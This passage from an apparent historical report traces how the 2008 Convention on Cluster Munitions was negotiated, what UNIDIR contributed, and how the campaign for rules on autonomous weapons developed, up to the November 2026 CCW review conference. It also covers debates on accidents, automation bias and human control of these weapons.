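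The M85 study probably did not cause this change by itself. The seven governments steering the Oslo Process (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru) circulated the new wording about three weeks before the study's findings were presented in Vienna. But Dullum had given preliminary results to an ICRC meeting in April. After that meeting, New Zealand's ambassador, Don MacKay, said that dealing with cluster munitions had become "a whole lot harder". The full study then made it difficult to restore the old wording.

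Participation also grew, from 49 governments in Oslo to 68 in Lima and 138 in Vienna. Many of the newcomers were developing countries that cared more about the weapon's effects than about its military uses. In May 2007 the aid organisation Handicap International reported 13,306 confirmed casualties of cluster munitions worldwide, almost 98 per cent of them civilians. Survivors, whom CCW delegates had rarely met, spoke at the conferences. In Vienna some states that had cluster munitions used the ICRC's phrase "inaccurate and unreliable" to argue that accurate and reliable types should stay legal. The ICRC replied that the phrase described virtually every cluster munition used until then.

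About 15 states, mostly American allies, opposed the new approach, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. At a conference in Wellington in February 2008, they tried to get their exceptions into the draft immediately. MacKay, the chair, refused to negotiate the text before the final conference and attached their proposals in a separate document.

### The definition agreed in Dublin

The final negotiations opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008. MacKay took charge of the definition. He heard the case for each exception in open meetings, asked what it would mean for civilians, and often called on King for a technical opinion. The resulting Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts munitions that release only flares, smoke or chaff, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. A weapon that releases explosive submunitions to attack targets on the ground escapes the ban only if it meets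 all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each also has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs down and leaves it inoperable.

*How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) quotes the first week's draft in full, and the weight condition is not in it. Negotiators added the condition in the second week, building on an idea of Dullum's that Norway had proposed. It rules out the small bomblets that armies scatter in large numbers, such as the French "Ogre", which weighed 244 grams and was packed 63 to an artillery shell. The exemption has no condition based on failure rate, and it does cover a few advanced anti-tank shells, such as Germany's SMArt 155.

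Many developing countries had wanted no exemption for explosive submunitions. Slađan Vučković, a Serbian army deminer who lost both arms to a bomblet, had also campaigned for a total ban. He told Borrie that the definition disappointed him but was perhaps the best campaigners could get.

The last dispute was about military operations with allies outside the treaty. The United States did not attend the Dublin conference but had warned its allies that a ban could disrupt joint operations. The treaty therefore lets its parties take part in operations with states that still use cluster munitions, a provision that campaigners sharply criticised. Britain had been trying to keep a helicopter rocket that releases bomblets. On 28 May the prime minister, Gordon Brown, told his delegation to support a ban on all cluster munitions in British service, and the conference reached agreement that evening.

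On 30 May, 107 states, including Britain, France and Germany, adopted the convention. The seven states with cluster munitions that had opposed strong rules in the CCW had stayed out of the entire process.

### What the UNIDIR project contributed

In its closing statement in Dublin, Norway described the new convention as "disarmament as humanitarian action", the name of Borrie's project. The wording shows that Norwegian diplomats knew about the project, which their government had helped fund, but it doesn't show that the project had changed their policy.

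UNIDIR's practical help is easier to document. In March 2006 it co-organised a private meeting near Geneva at which officials, campaigners and ICRC staff discussed what to do if the CCW failed. It also drafted a background paper for the Oslo conference, and Norway later issued the paper. At the conference, UNIDIR's director, Patricia Lewis, argued for acting on the evidence already available. Borrie and some colleagues also commented on the steering group's plans.

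The main decisions had other origins. Steffen Kongstad, the diplomat who ran Norway's effort, missed the private meeting because a snowstorm stranded him in Munich. He had already learned from the Ottawa Process that he would need a core group of governments and a strong campaign. The Norwegian government's promise to act also predated the meeting near Geneva and Borrie's advice in London.

Borrie believes that the Oslo Process vindicated some of the project's ideas. The project had advised willing states to negotiate without the states that were blocking progress, and they did. The M85 study is also a better example of cognitive diversity than anything in the project's own volumes, because a physicist, a bomb disposal expert and a campaigner together found something that diplomats had missed for years. But Østern had been considering such a study since May 2006, and Borrie's account does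 not link it to UNIDIR. Norwegian officials and campaigners had learned many of the same lessons directly from the landmine ban, so UNIDIR most likely helped a process that would have gone ahead without it.

The project's most distinctive contribution may be its history of the cluster munition negotiations. According to Disarmament Insight, a blog that grew out of the project, Borrie proposed the book to Norway's foreign ministry in 2007, when nobody knew whether the talks would succeed. His team had found no comparable narrative of the landmine negotiations and wanted to record these talks before memories faded.

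### The campaign groups' achievement and the treaties today

In *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, Petrova (2018) argues that the campaign groups moved questions about the use of force from a closed circle of commanders and arms control diplomats into public debate. She uses "immanent critique" to mean judging a practice by the standards its defenders profess. The M85 study fits this description well, since it compared the 1 per cent standard that governments had chosen with results in war.

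Petrova rejects the realist view that states ban only weapons they have no use for. Britain's decision in Dublin supports her argument, because its army had fired M85s in Iraq in 2003 and its negotiators had fought to keep other types. She also disagrees with radical critics who think such treaties make war and American dominance look legitimate. She argues that the two bans restrained American policy and undermined its legitimacy. That restraint has looked weaker since 2023, when the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine.

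In late 2026 the landmine treaty has about 160 parties and the cluster munition convention about 110, but both have lost members. In March 2025 Lithuania, one of the 25 states that had called for action in 2006, became the first state to leave the cluster munition convention. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The treaties' other members have continued to meet. Fruet (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that states gathered in Laos in the autumn to discuss cluster munitions. The withdrawals suggest that humanitarian arguments are least persuasive to governments that expect an invasion.

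### From cluster munitions to autonomous weapons

In October 2012 a group of NGOs met in New York and formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A month later Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army deployed them. The campaign launched in London on 23 April 2013, and a human-shaped robot handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square.

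Many leaders of the autonomous weapons campaign had worked on the earlier bans. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch became its coordinator. Borrie names her among the landmine campaigners whose experience the Cluster Munition Coalition used. She had also written in UNIDIR's 2006 volume, but she was already an established landmine campaigner by then, and there is no sign that the project led her to autonomous weapons. Her colleague Steve Goose had co-chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition. Richard Moyes, another former co-chair, and Thomas Nash, the coalition's former coordinator, ran Article 36, a British group that helped found the new campaign. Mines Action Canada and the Nobel Women's Initiative, which Jody Williams chaired, were also founders.

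In *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) find it strange that these groups chose to campaign against autonomous weapons. The weapons had no identifiable victims, no government had offered to lead as Canada and Norway had in earlier campaigns, and some humanitarian experts thought robots might harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. Campaigns on nuclear weapons and on explosive weapons in towns were already competing for attention. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen attribute the choice mainly to professional networks. Experienced campaigners had skills and contacts they could reuse, and reasons to claim a new issue before others did.

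This explains why the campaigns shared people and methods better than it explains why the new one took up autonomous weapons. Concern about these weapons came partly from outside the disarmament field. The roboticist Noel Sharkey and three other academics had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and the committee also helped start the campaign. The slogan "ban killer robots" was as simple as any against landmines, although Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also say that the case for a ban was too complex for a simple message.

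The lack of victims created a problem, because the cluster munition campaign had won largely with evidence from the field. Autonomous weapons had left no equivalent of the strike sites in Lebanon, and campaigners hoped they never would. They therefore cited the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments had adopted before any army used the weapon in battle. Human Rights Watch knew that case at first hand and later set out the comparison in a paper, *Precedent for Preemption*. The laser ban also came from the CCW, with US support, so it offered hope of a treaty that included the major military powers.

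## Autonomous weapons at the United Nations, 2014–2026

In 2013, the year the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched, the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts first met in May 2014. At their 2016 review conference, the parties set up a more formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party. The parties had taken up the subject unusually early, but ten years later they had still not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

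### UNIDIR's papers and Borrie's part in them

UNIDIR began publishing on autonomous weapons in 2014, in a series called "The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies". It wanted to help governments decide which uses of autonomy in weapons are legitimate. The first paper suggested how to frame the discussion. The second examined "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36 had promoted but governments had not defined. Later papers dealt with ethics, weapons at sea and accidents.

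In October 2014 Borrie gave a talk in New York on catastrophic failures in complex systems and what they implied for meaningful human control. He returned to the subject in Geneva on 11 April 2016. *Unintentional risks* (Borrie, 2016) defined unintentional risks as those that arise if autonomous weapons "do not behave in ways intended by their designers and operators". Borrie asked whether anyone had mapped such risks systematically and whether there was a workable way to prevent catastrophic failures. He also asked whether it was enough to settle who would be responsible for an attack, the question that dominated the CCW talks.

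UNIDIR answered these questions more fully in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). In the paper, it cited Borrie's New York talk and thanked him and 13 others for contributing to an expert meeting that April. He probably influenced the choice of subject, but the paper names no individual author, and UNIDIR took sole responsibility for its views.

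### How autonomous weapons could fail

UNIDIR relied heavily on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, so operators may not be able to tell which part has failed. They are also "tightly coupled", which means there is no slack between the parts, so a trivial error in one can immediately affect the next and spread through the system before anyone understands what is happening.

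UNIDIR's example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators did not believe some of their instrument readings because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave. Someone supervising an autonomous weapon may have less information than those operators had, since an underwater drone cannot stay in constant contact and a stealthy aircraft may have to keep radio silence.

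The operator may also have less time. In "flash crashes", trading algorithms have reacted to each other so quickly that a small disturbance became a collapse in prices. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who spoke at the same Geneva event as Borrie, warned of a "flash war" in which opposing autonomous weapons similarly set each other off.

Testing would reduce these risks only partly. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, and in 2016 engineers could not fully explain what such a system had learned or prove how it would behave, so they could only try it out in many situations. Google had driven its experimental cars more than two million kilometres on real roads and said it needed to do considerably more. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for a weapon that chooses its own targets. A weapon permitted to attack any unidentified moving vehicle might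 fail to recognise that an ambulance or a bus full of civilians had entered the area. An enemy would also try to jam, hack or deceive it.

The usual answer was to have a person watch the weapon and intervene if necessary. UNIDIR thought this insufficient, because automation often makes the operator's job harder. Instead of performing the task, the operator has to work out what the machine is doing, notice when it is wrong and react in time. People in this position tend to trust the computer and stop looking for evidence against it, a habit called automation bias that has contributed to accidents in aviation and medicine. Commanders might also accept weaker supervision for military reasons, for instance by choosing radio silence over a link that would let them stop the weapon. UNIDIR feared that operators would become scapegoats for machines they could not reasonably understand or control.

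High reliability theorists are more optimistic. They cite aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers, who run dangerous systems with few accidents because they train constantly and worry about small failures. UNIDIR doubted that these methods would work for weapons designed to operate largely without people. Its doubt seems right for weapons sent far away for long periods, but less so for a defensive gun on a ship with its crew nearby.

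### Foreseeable accidents and recorded victims

UNIDIR warned of accidents with autonomous weapons that had not yet happened, drawing on experience with reactors, aircraft and financial markets. Governments that accepted this argument would not have to wait for casualties before acting, as they had with mines and cluster munitions, where the campaigns began with people the weapons had already hurt. The argument also gave armed forces a reason to be careful, since an autonomous weapon could kill their own soldiers or escalate a crisis by mistake.

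UNIDIR suggested that governments could ban autonomous weapons, or suspend their introduction until they had agreed how to prevent accidents and check compliance. It thought such a system would work only if those who wanted the weapons had to show that the weapons were safe. The burden of proof had shifted similarly in the Oslo Process, but negotiators there had physical evidence from Lebanon. UNIDIR was asking governments to shift it before any such evidence existed. It conceded that the prospects for a ban or moratorium seemed dim.

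The argument also has a gap, because Perrow's theory implies that accidents will eventually happen but doesn't predict how often. A government can reply that soldiers make terrible mistakes too, and that machines might make fewer. Neither side can settle the point without accident records from comparable operations.

By 2026 drones had claimed many more victims, but there was no clear record of harm from autonomy. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan that year, but describes such drones as semi-autonomous and still controlled remotely by people. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, however, calls autonomous weapons "already a reality". Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Investigators also face a problem that deminers in Lebanon did not, because a drone's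 remains may not show whether a person or a computer chose the target.

### Rosert and Sauer on the campaign's strategy

In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers, looking at the issue, the actors and the institution in each case. They supported regulating autonomous weapons, but thought the campaign's strategy was unlikely to produce a binding treaty because it followed past successes too closely.

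The campaign against autonomous weapons differs most from those against mines and blinding lasers in what it is trying to ban. A mine is an object and a blinding laser is a device built for one purpose, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a missile, a drone or a ship, so it is difficult to say exactly what a ban would cover. The leading military powers also expect far more from autonomy than they did from either of the earlier weapons.

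The actors look more like those in earlier campaigns, since the campaign had experienced leaders and the support of many scientists. It also had allies in government, and in 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty. But none of these countries was a leading developer of the weapons, and there was no sign of a policy change like the American one on blinding lasers. Campaigners were also still working in the CCW, while the landmine campaign had succeeded only after leaving it.

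Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to consider forums other than the CCW. They also recommended relying less on the claim that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, because better technology might make it false, and more on the claim that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity. Finally, they recommended asking for an obligation to keep weapons under human control, which would be easier to formulate than a ban on a category of weapon.

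The advice about dignity also exposes a weakness in UNIDIR's safety argument, since engineers might fix some of the faults that cause accidents. In 2026, ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds made the ethical case in similar terms, telling NPR that the problem was "not something that you can fix with better technology". But appeals to dignity have a difficulty too. A landmine also kills without anybody deciding to kill the person who steps on it, yet governments banned mines mainly because of the damage they did to civilians.

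### The campaign's new demands and the case for leaving the CCW

The campaign had started to change its demands before Rosert and Sauer's article appeared. At first it simply asked for a ban, but in November 2019 it proposed a treaty with a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, bans on systems that raised fundamental moral or legal problems, and further duties for other systems. From 2021 the ICRC also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restricting the rest. These proposals largely meet the objection that autonomy is too broad to ban, but they do not solve the problem of the forum.

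In *An Agenda for Action*, published in November 2022, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic proposed that willing governments negotiate outside the CCW, either in an independent process like those of Ottawa and Oslo or through the UN General Assembly, which had set up the talks on the 2017 nuclear weapons ban. Either process could have a deadline and decide by vote.

One objection is that the states developing the weapons would stay out. Japan's government raised a similar concern in 2024, when it told the UN that effective rules needed consensus and the participation of countries with advanced technology. Human Rights Watch and the clinic answered that a strong treaty without the major powers would be better than a weak one with them, since it could stigmatise the weapons and influence states that had not joined. The landmine treaty's effect on states outside it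 supports this argument. But stigma works best when others can see who is breaking the rule, and an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. A government can also change from one to the other with new software.

There was also a possible route within the CCW. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the campaign now calls itself, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, a narrow majority. It pointed out that under the treaty's Article 8 a majority of the parties can have a negotiating conference convened. But states that are ready to negotiate may not be willing to force a conference on Russia and the United States, and such a conference would still have to agree on how to adopt a protocol.

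### The expert group's text

The experts had been working since 2024 under instructions the parties gave them in 2023. CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025) repeats those instructions, which were to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Instrument" could mean a binding protocol or a voluntary document, so governments that disagreed about which it should be could still work on the contents.

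The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, organised the work around a draft that he revised during the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that 42 states said at the September 2025 session that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft. By that December the group had provisionally agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as the chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee.

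According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, the result was that states should operate the weapons under a responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area, and make it possible to stop them where feasible. States should also guard against automation bias and cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. UNIDIR had raised several of these concerns ten years earlier, though there is no evidence that its paper was the source.

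But the experts could not agree on what to prohibit. The ICRC complained that they had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war. It also said that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support but was left out of the final text. Such a ban would have come closest to addressing UNIDIR's main worry. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also finds that the report understates the group's progress, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

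### The review conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations was strongest where no state had a veto. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Halfway through it, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

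The United States wanted a voluntary document. In a paper of 4 November it argued that governments could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It said that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol within a year. They wanted to settle the remaining disagreements in the negotiations themselves, without another round of preliminary talks. 日本時事新聞 compares these proposals with another in the conference papers and with the final decision:

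| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

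Russia objected even to the agenda, and the parties never formally adopted it or their rules of procedure. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations continued informally to get around Russia's veto.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules, as did Russia and the United States. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" but not a binding protocol. Britain, France and Germany had accepted the cluster munition ban in 2008, so more states were now reluctant. In the final hours Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing.

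The parties reached agreement at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The experts are to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, setting out how the laws of war apply to these weapons and how states should put those rules into practice. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Their report requires consensus, so any state that opposes a protocol can block that recommendation in 2028.

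The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the experts now have to write the instrument itself. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that one remained possible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

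Campaigners were much less satisfied. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it set no clear path to a binding treaty. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said armies were already using autonomous technology on the battlefield and delay put civilians at risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, said states had decided it was enough to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiations immediately, but thought the large majority in favour was a strong signal.
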